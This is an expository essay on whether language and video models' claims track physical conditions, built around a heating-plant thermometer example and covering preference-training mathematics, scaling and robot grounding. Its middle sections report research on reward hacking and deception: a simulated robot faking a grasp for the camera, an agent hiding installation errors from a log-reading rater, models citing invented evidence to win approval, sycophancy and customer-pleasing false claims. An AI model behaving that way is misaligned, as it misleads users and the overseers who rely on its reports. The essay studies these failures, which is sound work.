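They still disagree with Harnad about what connects a word to its referent. He requires a present ability, and they require a history. A robot that came together by chance and could sort apples from pears would meet that part of Harnad's standard, but it would fail theirs because it lacks the right history. A text-only model with the right training could meet their standard even though it can't sort physical objects. Testing existing models can't show which definition is correct. Harnad's is closer to what the operator of a heating plant needs, because it requires that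 the system can tell hot water from cold.

### Representing the appropriate thing to write

Ruyant argued in 2026 that a model represents appropriate linguistic production. As Reynolds describes the view, the norms of appropriateness that developers tune a model towards determine what it represents. If a model outputs "80 °C" when the water is at 62 °C, it has misrepresented the water on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, but on Ruyant's it has misrepresented what it would be appropriate to write.

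If accuracy is one of the norms, the output is wrong on both accounts, and checking with a thermometer will show this. The accounts differ more when accuracy isn't the aim. If a user asks for a short story set in a heating plant, "the water was at 80 °C" may be appropriate even though there is no tank. Ruyant's view handles this easily, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière need to say that the function of stating facts applies only in some conversations. That seems possible, since people also write both fiction and reports, but it makes the function of any one state harder to identify.

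Reynolds thinks accounts of fine-tuning conflict partly because they are meant to explain different things. In his view, an account can explain what counts as an appropriate output, or what a state represents, without establishing whether rater feedback corrects errors about the tank.

### Unfamiliar content

If selection for useful information is enough for content, simple machines may have it too. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 summary, asked how a language model differs from a PID controller, a common device that can adjust a water heater according to the gap between the measured and the desired temperature. People tune the controller's internal states for successful behaviour as well. Teleosemanticists can reply that these states may be about the water's temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière could easily accept this, since they deny that content brings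 understanding or a mind.

They are less sure what a network's content would be. Its training is very unlike any animal's history, so its states may track features of the world that don't match human concepts. Suppose a state in the tank model tracked how close the water was to the temperature at which operators start to complain. In one plant, this state would rise and fall with the temperature, and a researcher with a probe might label it "temperature". The label would be wrong in a plant where operators started to complain at a different temperature.

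It can also be unclear which part of a system has the content. Many systems now combine a language model with stored records, software tools and a separate planner. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the model, to one of the other parts, or to the whole process as it runs, and suggest that different parts may acquire content through different histories. An engineer can compare the system's final statements with a thermometer without settling this, but if the statements are wrong, she will need to know which part to repair.

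## Does preference training make a model's claims more accurate?

Preference training can make a model's claims more or less accurate, depending on whether raters tend to prefer correct outputs or wrong ones. Even a slight preference among raters matters, because training can turn it into something the model does almost every time. Raters also often can't see what an output describes.

### From comparisons to scores

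Developers later adapted the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) for language models. In its experiments, people watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots or Atari games and chose the better clip in each pair. With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots learned to move almost as well as those trained on the true score.

With a language model, the rater compares two answers to the same question. Developers then fit a reward model using a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

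P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(a) is the score of answer a. If two answers have the same score, the formula predicts that raters will prefer each one half the time. If a is 1 point ahead, it predicts that raters will prefer a 73 per cent of the time, and if a is 2 points ahead, 88 per cent. Chess ratings predict results in much the same way.

Nobody knows the scores in advance. Developers adjust the reward model to make the average of this loss over all the comparisons as small as possible:

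loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

The loss is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher than the other answer, and about 2.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points lower.

Preference training uses only the differences between answers' scores. Adding 10 points to the score of every answer to a question would not change the predictions or the loss, so no particular score means "true". If both answers in a comparison are false, a rater who has to choose will still pick one, and training will raise its score relative to the other's.

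### From scores to a trained model

Developers next adjust the language model to produce outputs with high scores, while penalising it for drifting away from the original model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the output, π is the model in training and π_ref is the original model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the outputs of the model in training. It is zero when the two models give every output the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for outputs similar to those the raters compared. It also discourages the model from giving one high-scoring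 answer every time.

The ideal solution has a simple form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

This solution shows how training can amplify a small preference. For example, an operator might write, "The tank's at 80 °C, isn't it?", when the water is at 62 °C. The original model agrees half the time and corrects her half the time. If 60 per cent of raters prefer the answer that agrees, it will score about 0.4 points higher than the correction. With β at 1, the trained model agrees 60 per cent of the time. With β at 0.1, it agrees 98 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent of raters preferred the correction instead, the model trained with β at 0.1 would correct her 98 per cent of the time.

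Direct preference optimisation, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without a separate reward model. They rearrange the ideal solution to express the score in terms of the two models:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels when we subtract one score from the other. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself, where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one:

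loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

Each adjustment raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the adjustment is larger when the model ranks the rejected answer higher.

None of these formulas includes the water's temperature. As in the earlier example of raters with and without a thermometer, the temperature affects the reward only through what the raters can see or check.

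A choice between two answers also supplies at most one bit of information, and in the ideal solution, any output that the original model would never produce still has zero probability. So preference training mostly selects among things the pretrained model could already produce. That selection can help a lot. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. We might want a model to have learned that the misconception exists, but not to repeat it in half of its answers on the subject.

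### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object while raters watched through a camera. The robot instead learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was holding the object. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the raters judge depth.

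If a real grasp and a fake one look the same on video, raters have no basis for preferring either, and the reward model will give both the same score. More comparisons from the same camera would not help raters tell the two apart.

Suppose, for illustration, that a real attempt at grasping succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and that a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0. Real attempts then earn 0.3 on average. The fake always looks right and earns 1, so training will favour it.

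Now add a second camera, which exposes a fake with probability q. If an exposed fake earns 0, faking earns 1 − q on average, so real attempts earn more only if q is above 0.7. If an exposed fake earns −1 instead, faking earns (1 − q) − q, or 1 − 2q, and real attempts earn more if q is above 0.35. The required value of q also depends on how good the robot is at grasping:

| Real attempts that succeed | q needed if an exposed fake earns 0 | q needed if an exposed fake earns −1 |
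|---|---|---|
| 5% | above 0.95 | above 0.475 |
| 30% | above 0.70 | above 0.35 |
| 60% | above 0.40 | above 0.20 |
| 90% | above 0.10 | above 0.05 |

The second camera therefore has to be most reliable at the start of training, when the robot can hardly grasp anything. If faking a grasp earns more reward than attempting one at that stage, the robot gets little practice at real grasping and may never become good enough for honest attempts to earn more.

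Penalizing exposed fakes makes the problem easier, but nobody sets that penalty directly in preference training. It exists only if raters prefer an honest failure to a fake they have caught.

### Raters with a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a general result about raters who see only part of what happened. In their model, the rater sees some evidence, such as a video or a log, and forms a belief about what probably happened. The rater then prefers whichever attempt has the higher expected value under that belief. Training on these preferences favours attempts that look valuable, whether or not they are. For any attempt:

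apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

Behaviour that looks best but isn't has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best behaviour. It must therefore make raters overestimate more, underestimate less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first effect "deceptive inflation", and the robot hand is an example. They call the second "overjustification", which means sacrificing real value to make a good impression. Their example is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work she did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything.

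The paper illustrates both effects with an AI agent that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. When the log doesn't mention a package, the rater can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. If the rater thinks hidden errors are unlikely, hiding them becomes the agent's best strategy. In another case, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on long, detailed logs, which the rater dislikes. If the rater is too suspicious of silence, training favours the long logs anyway. So telling raters to be more sceptical can stop the agent from hiding errors but lead it to produce logs they dislike.

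The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a rater who always sees the same evidence when the same thing happens. It also leaves open the possibility that the best-looking behaviour is the best behaviour. If the rater reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved, average apparent value would equal average true value. Lang and colleagues consider those conditions unrealistic, and the raters watching the robot hand presumably didn't know how often it was faking.

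Lang and colleagues show that developers can sometimes correct for the rater's limited view, but that even unlimited comparisons and a perfect account of the rater's beliefs can fail to determine the rater's true values. In the installation example, a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors. Developers can learn from the preferences only how much the rater values the two cases on average, so the preferences fit a rater who hates the command as well as one who loves it. Taking the limited view into account led to the best behaviour in three of four small simulated tests, and the researchers attributed one of those three results to luck. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem because it learns from the same preferences.

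### Gains where raters can check

Preference training can also be part of a large improvement in accuracy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early and influential case. The researchers hired 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank outputs. They first trained GPT-3, a pretrained model, to imitate the answers, and then trained it on the rankings. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising a document, it made up information in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

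A rater can check a summary by reading the document, so we would expect preferences to favour accuracy on this kind of task. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the rankings, because the sample answers may have produced some of it. InstructGPT still made up facts and sometimes answered a question as if its false premise were true.

Raters may still misjudge an answer when they have a document to check it against. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when raters can find the answer but have little time. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the form of preference training that uses a reward model. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes and access to the passage. In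 the other task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and raters with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

The researchers trained two models to answer questions. One used a reward model based on judgements of this particular task, and the other used general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Their raters usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in the collection. People then judged outputs from before and after training.

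| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the raters' overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent, above the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

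After training, the model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One wrong answer cited detailed economic figures, and a rater wrote that the statistics showed it was correct. The model's programs were harder to read, and incorrect programs often passed every test the raters wrote. The raters had not become lazier, since they still used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

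Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether the output was correct. The models' outputs then became correct more often, and the remaining errors misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, not the training procedure, caused the problem. They also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, but it did little better than chance. The method had been almost perfect at finding flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them.

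### When the reward is a satisfied customer

Wen and colleagues asked raters to judge correctness, but many real rewards come from people asked something else, such as whether they were satisfied. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how such rewards affect a model's factual claims. They took the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard for truth.

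Liang and colleagues' main experiment used a simulated shop. A customer wanted a product with a certain feature, and an AI assistant had a table of product information that the customer couldn't see. The table showed that the cheapest product had the feature in a third of the 3,600 cases and lacked it in another third. In the remaining third, the table didn't include this information. They compared a small open model, Llama-3-8b, before and after training for immediate customer satisfaction. Another AI model classified the assistant's claims.

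| The assistant's table | Claimed the feature, before training | Claimed the feature, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, a customer learned less from hearing that the product had the feature. The table supported about 73 per cent of such claims before training and about 39 per cent afterwards. If the assistant had always claimed the feature, the table would have supported 33 per cent of its claims.

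The model could still use the table. Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and took the probability it gave each answer as its "belief". They then measured how strongly these beliefs correlated with what it told customers. Their Bullshit Index is one minus the size of this correlation, so it is near 1 if claims are uncorrelated with beliefs, and near 0 if the model always reports its beliefs or always states the opposite. The index rose by about 0.29 after training. They conclude that training mostly changed the model's claims, not its beliefs.

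This conclusion is plausible, but a multiple-choice answer is also a model output, so it is weaker evidence about the model's internal states than the interventions on Othello-GPT.

Some of the harm came from statements that were literally true. For example, an assistant might mention a fund's strong past returns and leave out its high risk, an omission that checking each sentence separately would not catch. Liang and colleagues estimated that such statements did nearly twice as much harm to customers' decisions after training.

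One possible remedy is to ask customers for ratings after they have found out what the product is like. Waiting is slow, so *RLHS* (2025) has raters look at simulated outcomes before they judge. In three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people, training on these ratings left users better off than training on immediate ratings, and satisfaction stayed high. The simulation gives raters some of the information they lacked, but that information is only as accurate as the simulation's predictions.

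### Agreeing with the user

A model can also earn approval by agreeing with whatever the user already thinks, which researchers call sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes it worse. Their analysis covers any behaviour that an output either shows or doesn't, so we can apply it to correctness first. Let p be the probability that the original model answers a certain question correctly. If training is gentle, meaning that β is large, then:

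change in p ≈ p(1 − p) × (average score of correct answers − average score of incorrect answers) / β

Accuracy therefore improves when the reward model scores the original model's correct answers higher, on average, than its incorrect ones. If the original model always gives the same verdict, p(1 − p) is zero and training has no other verdict to reinforce.

For sycophancy, the formula compares the scores of answers that agree with a user's false belief with the scores of answers that correct it. Shapira and colleagues trace the difference to the raters' choices. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters well, the difference equals the average log-odds that they choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one.

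Averages can be misleading here, though. Suppose the original model has ten equally likely answers that agree with the user, plus a correction. Raters prefer nine of the ten to the correction 60 per cent of the time, but the tenth is so obviously false that they prefer it only 1 per cent of the time. The tenth answer pulls the agreeing answers' average score below the correction's, so very gentle training slightly reduces agreement. Stronger training increases agreement, because the model can drop the tenth answer and keep the other nine. Shapira and colleagues warn that a few answers with unusually high scores can reverse the effect in this way.

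They then measured the difference in several public reward models. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the reward model gave the agreeing answers a higher average score than the correcting ones.

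Next, they generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made the results more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. The same reward model can therefore make answers more accurate on most questions and less accurate on a large minority. They also found that a model was more sycophantic after full preference training than before it.

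These rates come from answers written to specification, and companies' private reward models may do better. But Shapira and colleagues cite evidence that sycophancy persists in the most advanced systems. They suggest that raters might reward it because they find agreement kinder or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are an important reason, models trained on people's ratings of answers to their own questions should be more sycophantic than models trained on independent raters' ratings, but the researchers haven't tested this.

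One proposed remedy for sycophancy subtracts a fixed penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The right penalty provably stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible in other respects. Using it requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when an answer agrees only by implication. It also requires knowing which beliefs are false. Developers can look up general knowledge, but checking an operator's claim that her tank is at 80 °C requires somebody to measure the water.

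### Rewards from automatic checks

In mathematics and programming, developers can replace the rater's opinion with an automatic check. For formal proofs, they can use a proof checker, a program that tests whether each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. For code, they can use unit tests. Flattery and a confident tone don't affect the result of either check.

An automatic check can still be too weak. Wen and colleagues automatically rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, and this produced programs that passed those tests but were incorrect. When they rewarded only programs that passed every test, an average of 34 per problem, correctness improved. Shapira and colleagues say that if an automatic reward favours wrong answers, the developers have specified it badly. If a reward based on human preferences favours wrong answers, it may accurately reflect what people like.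 A bad test is probably easier to fix, because a programmer can add the missing case, whereas developers can't easily change what people like.

But these checks establish formal facts, such as whether a program returns the expected number. For example, an automatic check can reward a model for calculating that a 10-kilowatt heater needs about 63 minutes to warm 500 litres of water from 62 °C to 80 °C, ignoring heat losses. If the water is really at 50 °C, heating it will take about 105 minutes. The arithmetic was correct, and no amount of training on such problems would reveal that the starting temperature was wrong. A reward can also depend on a physical outcome, such as whether a robot lifted an object or what a laboratory instrument measured, but it is then only as accurate as the measurement.

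## Do more compute and more data close the gap?

More data reduces random errors, but it can't reduce an error that all of the data share. Developers keep training larger networks on more data, and the results keep improving. How far this can narrow the gap between a model's claims and physical conditions depends on which errors cause it.

### A billion readings from one thermometer

Suppose the water in the tank is at 62 °C and its thermometer reads 2 °C too high. The readings also vary at random around 64 °C, with a standard deviation of 1 °C. Someone who doesn't know about the fault estimates the temperature by averaging the readings.

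The typical random error in such an average, called the standard error, is 1 °C divided by the square root of the number of readings. It is about 0.03 °C for a thousand readings and 0.00003 °C for a billion. More readings bring the average closer to 64 °C, but they don't reduce the 2 °C bias.

Extra readings can also make people more confident in the wrong answer. With one reading, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 2 °C either side of the reading and includes the true temperature, 62 °C, about half the time. With ten readings, the interval extends only 0.6 °C either side of a mean near 64 °C, so it almost never includes the true temperature.

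### When two hypotheses predict the same data

The readings fit a tank at 62 °C with a thermometer that reads 2 °C high. They fit a tank at 64 °C with an accurate thermometer equally well. Bayes' rule gives the effect of new data on the odds between two hypotheses:

new odds = old odds × P(data | hypothesis A) / P(data | hypothesis B)

Each possible reading has the same probability whether the thermometer is accurate or faulty, so the likelihood ratio is always 1. If the operator starts out thinking the thermometer is nine times as likely to be accurate as faulty, she should still think so after a billion readings.

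Other measurements would separate the two hypotheses:

| Measurement | Water at 62 °C, thermometer 2 °C high | Water at 64 °C, thermometer accurate |
|---|---|---|
| More readings from the same thermometer | 64 °C | 64 °C |
| A reading from an accurate second thermometer | 62 °C | 64 °C |
| The first thermometer in melting ice | 2 °C | 0 °C |
| Energy used to heat 500 litres from 12 °C, ignoring losses | 29.1 kWh | 30.2 kWh |

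Suppose the second thermometer has the same random spread but no bias. It is then about 7.4 times as likely to read 62 °C when the water is at 62 °C as when it is at 64 °C. Ten readings that average 62 °C multiply the odds that the water is at 62 °C rather than 64 °C by about 485 million. If the second thermometer had the same bias as the first, those readings would not change the odds at all.

Putting the thermometer in ice is an intervention, and some questions can't be answered without one. For example, a lamp in the plant might light up whenever the burner starts, either because the burner switches it on or because a thermostat switches on both. Film of the plant running normally fits both explanations, but if someone disconnects the burner, the lamp will still light only if the thermostat controls it.

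A network that only watches videos can't try anything out. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an argument against learning physics from video. However, many videos show people intervening, such as by knocking over a tower of blocks. The survey *World Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether passively observed video is enough.

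When the data underdetermine the hypothesis, the one a learner reaches depends on its prior bias, such as a bias towards simple laws or towards treating thermometers as accurate. That bias may well lead it to the correct hypothesis, but if the bias is wrong, more of the same data won't correct it.

### The case for scale

Large models are trained on data from many sources. If a hundred thermometers have independent biases, typically about 2 °C in either direction, the bias of their average will typically be about 0.2 °C. With ten thousand thermometers, it will be about 0.02 °C. Adding instruments can therefore reduce bias as if it were random error. The same applies to text by many people who make different mistakes. It applies much less when their mistakes have a common cause, for instance if every thermometer is near the top of the tank, where the water is warmer, or if every manual copied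 its figures from the same source.

A larger dataset is also more likely to include rare cross-checks. If one reading in a million comes from an accurate thermometer, a thousand readings will probably include none, but a billion will include about a thousand. That is enough to reveal the fault if the record shows which instrument produced each reading. A network trained to predict both instruments would have to learn that they differ by 2 °C. But it should still output 64 °C when predicting the faulty one, so learning to predict readings isn't the same as learning to report the temperature.

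Another reason to take scale seriously is that some past predictions about what text could not teach were wrong. Newer language models gave decent advice about bears and catapults, though Bender and Koller had expected a system trained only on text to fail at this. Different networks' representations also become somewhat more alike as the networks improve. Supporters of video training argue that a network can't keep predicting the next frame correctly unless it learns how objects move. The success of language models shows that text contained more information about the world than critics thought, but not that a model can recover information the text lacks.

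Better models may also choose better tests. For example, a better model might propose putting a thermometer in melting ice, where a weaker one might propose taking another thousand readings with it. This may be scale's most useful contribution, but a person or robot would still have to carry out the test and return the result.

### Balls at the wrong speed

Video generators are a good test of these arguments because researchers can compare the motion in a video with a physical law. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained networks from scratch on videos of simulated balls, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. Each network received the first three frames of a video and generated the rest.

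In the simplest case, a ball moved at constant speed. For speeds and sizes within the training range, a small network trained on 30,000 videos had an average speed error of 0.022. A network about 14 times larger, trained on 3 million videos, had an error of 0.012, close to the measurement method's own error of 0.010. Outside the training range, the larger network's error was 0.427, and neither more videos nor larger networks reliably reduced it.

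Kang and colleagues also trained networks only on videos of slow balls (speeds from 1.0 to 1.25) and fast balls (3.75 to 4.0). When the opening frames showed a ball at a speed in between, the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down towards a speed from the training data. The training videos fit both the law that a ball keeps its speed and a rule that balls always move at one of the training speeds, so more videos at those speeds could not distinguish the two. When the researchers included some of the missing speeds while keeping the total at 200,000 videos, the network did better at the speeds that were still missing.

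The result was even clearer for colour and shape. After training on red balls and blue squares, a network that was shown a blue ball turned it into a square. Networks put colour before shape in all 1,400 tests. Every training video fitted both the rule that objects keep their shape and the rule that blue things are square.

More varied training helped with complicated scenes too. The researchers made videos in which four of eight kinds of object fell and collided, and people judged whether generated videos of new combinations looked physically plausible. They rejected 67 per cent of the videos from a model trained on six combinations and 10 per cent from one trained on 60. The second model also had ten times as many training videos, so this experiment alone can't separate the effects of variety and volume. People rejected 24 per cent of the videos from a smaller network trained on the same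 60 combinations, so network size mattered as well.

Some mistakes happened because the pictures lacked the necessary information. If a ball and a gap differ in width by less than a pixel, the opening frame doesn't show whether the ball will fit through. No number of videos at the same resolution would make this clear, but a sharper camera could.

These networks were small and their world was very simple. A commercial generator has probably trained on videos of balls at nearly every ordinary speed, so it may not fail in the same way. The experiment is better evidence about why a network might fail than about what the best current systems can do.

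### Have newer video generators learned physical laws?

A realistic video of a falling apple is weak evidence that a generator has learned about gravity. As *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out, the apple may fall only because the prompt described it falling. A better test uses a prompt that describes the situation but not the result.

Motamed and colleagues' benchmark, Physics-IQ, does this with films of 66 real experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. The generator receives the opening of a film and produces the next five seconds. Its score depends on how closely its video matches the real film, both in where, when and how much things move and in the images themselves. The researchers filmed each experiment twice and set 100 per cent at the level of agreement between the two takes. The best generator they tested scored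 29.5 per cent, and scores had no clear relation to how realistic the videos looked.

The best score on this benchmark had reached 62.6 by June 2026 (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026, *Physics-IQ Verified*), a large improvement in about a year and a half. The improvement came from a method that used a separate world model to guide the generator at inference time, so training on more video was probably not the only cause.

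Rädsch and colleagues found that the benchmark had biases. Of its 198 test videos, 69 had unclear prompts and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. They corrected these problems and changed the scoring, so the new scores of six generators, between 25 and 35, can't be compared directly with the 62.6. With the corrected videos and new scoring, clearer prompts raised the score of OpenAI's Sora 2 from 15.7 to 26.5, so some of its apparent failures at physics were due to unclear instructions. With the old prompts, a single run of Sora 2 from October 2025 had scored 40.6, compared with 15.7 in April 2026, so a product's score may not apply to the version people are using.

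Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, compared videos with physical laws instead of with films. They tested eight generators on 40 tasks, and the best, Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76 out of 100. Simple animations that followed the laws averaged 97.5 on the same measuring software, so the software probably isn't the main cause of the low scores.

The average hides large differences between tasks:

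| Task | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Water settles at the same level in connected vessels | 93.1 | 99.0 |
| Two charged spheres push each other apart | 10.9 | 98.3 |
| A dropped object falls a distance proportional to the square of the time | 18.0 | 34.5 |
| Floating ice with a stone inside melts | 0.0 | 15.0 |

Two generators did very well with the charged spheres, so the other generators' failures came from those particular systems and not from video training in general. Free fall is harder to explain this way. Every free-fall video passed an automatic check that the object was visible and the scene coherent, yet the average score was 26.6. Seedance 2.5 scored 29.5, below a generator that was much weaker overall. In the melting ice task, the water level should fall, because the stone sinks and then displaces less water than it did while the ice held it up. All eight generators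 scored zero for physics on this task and earned their few points only from the coherence check.

Gao and colleagues didn't test any video generators from OpenAI, Google or xAI, so their results can't show what the best available system gets wrong. Their scores also reflect human judgement imperfectly. When the software compared two videos of the same task, it agreed with a human rater 52 per cent of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 57 per cent of the time. *Benchmarking Thinking with Video Towards Law-Grounded Physical Intelligence*, which covers ten tasks in mechanics, also found that current video models were far from reliable simulators.

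Better information may not be enough if a model doesn't use it. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that take video and text on numerical questions about moving objects. The models relied more on facts memorised in training than on the videos. A model that did the same in the heating plant might output the usual 80 °C even if its input included an accurate reading of 62 °C.

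### Facts that appear only once

A model can make errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, because it has too little data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives a lower bound on the rate of these errors from the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once.

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in the data. If we removed one statement at random, there would be a 20 per cent chance that the other 999 didn't contain that person's birthday. Using this method of estimation, which goes back to Alan Turing, we can expect about 20 per cent of new questions from the same source to concern birthdays the model has never seen. A model that always answers has to guess in these cases, and a guessed date is right about once in 365 times, so the model's error rate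 on new questions will be at least about 20 per cent.

The bound applies to well-calibrated pretrained models, whose probabilities match how often things occur. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves an earlier version that holds even when the training data contain no factual errors. A model can avoid hallucinations by declining to answer, and can avoid some by looking up the fact.

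More data can greatly reduce this kind of error. If each statement mentions one of 1,000 people, all equally likely to come up, 1,000 statements will miss about 37 per cent of them, but 5,000 will miss less than 1 per cent. The error falls more slowly when many people are rarely mentioned. In the heating plant, new facts keep appearing, and data collected today cannot include tomorrow's temperature. A larger model may estimate that temperature better from the season and the time of day, but it would need a new reading to detect that the heater had failed overnight.

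*Why Language Models Hallucinate* treats errors copied from the training data, such as conspiracy theories, as a separate problem. Adding more copies of a false claim doesn't correct it, just as taking more readings from the faulty thermometer doesn't correct its error.

### Optimising too hard

Developers can also spend more computing power on preference training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) tested how far developers can optimise a model for high scores before its outputs get worse. The researchers used a "gold" reward model in place of people because collecting enough human judgements would have been very expensive. They trained other reward models on the gold model's choices, optimised outputs against those models, and checked the results with the gold model.

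The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the score being optimised continued to rise. The researchers call this overoptimisation. It happened both with reinforcement learning and when they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula for the gold score under reinforcement learning:

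R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data used to train it. The gold score is highest at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at d = e^(α/β). If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the score peaks at a KL divergence of about 20, and the gain is gone by about 148. Whatever the constants are, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence that gives the best result.

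Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve this problem. The 2024 study found that the same formula fitted results from methods such as direct preference optimisation, using GPT-4's judgements as the standard. Correcting for a preference for longer answers didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

More comparisons should make a reward model more accurate, but it isn't clear how much they delay the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study varied the number of comparisons but found no clear law for its effect.

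The 2022 experiment also leaves out an important source of error, the mistaken expectations that human raters can share. The gold model's choices counted as correct by definition, so the other reward models could differ from it only through their own limitations, such as too little data. If human raters all wrongly expect the tank to be at 80 °C, for example, more comparisons from them would only reinforce that mistake.

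## Does learning through a robot body close the gap?

Learning through a robot body can correct some errors that text would never expose. If a robot reaches for a cup and misses, the next camera image shows the cup still on the table, and that result doesn't depend on what people have written about cups. But training on such results mainly corrects errors that stop the robot from completing its task, and a robot can complete many tasks even if much of what it has learned is wrong.

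### Harnad's route from the senses to words

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) recounts Harnad's own solution to the symbol grounding problem, which starts with the senses. When a horse stands in front of a camera, the system first forms an iconic representation, an analogue copy of the pattern that the horse casts on the sensor. Comparing two copies can show that two animals look different. But every view of a horse produces a different copy, so the copies alone don't show which animals are horses. The system then reduces them to a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that distinguish horses from other things, and attaches the word "horse" to it. If the system has also grounded the word "stripes" this way, it could use the description "horse with stripes" to recognise a zebra the first time it saw one.

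Modern image classifiers already learn features of this kind from photographs, but Harnad doesn't think that is enough. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (December 2025), he still held that grounding requires the abilities tested by T3, his name for the robotic Turing test. He put particular weight on movement. The system must learn, by trial, error and correction, to do the right thing with the right kind of thing. For example, someone who learns which berries are edible by eating them is corrected when the wrong ones make them sick.

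Harnad thinks a learner might need to learn only about 1,000 words through its body, and could then learn the rest from definitions. The source of those definitions need not be grounded. A language model could teach a grounded robot the word "zebra" even if, as Harnad believes, the word means nothing to the model.

No existing robot comes close to passing T3, so the test is of little use for assessing a robot that can do only a few things well. Coelho Mollo and Millière also deny that linking a word to sensory states is enough to make it about horses.

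### The robot that collected soda cans

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought robots needed far fewer internal symbols than most researchers assumed. Many robots of the time built a description of the room, planned from it, and then moved. If somebody shifted a chair in the meantime, the plan failed. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks wrote that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date. A robot can look again instead of relying on a stored description.

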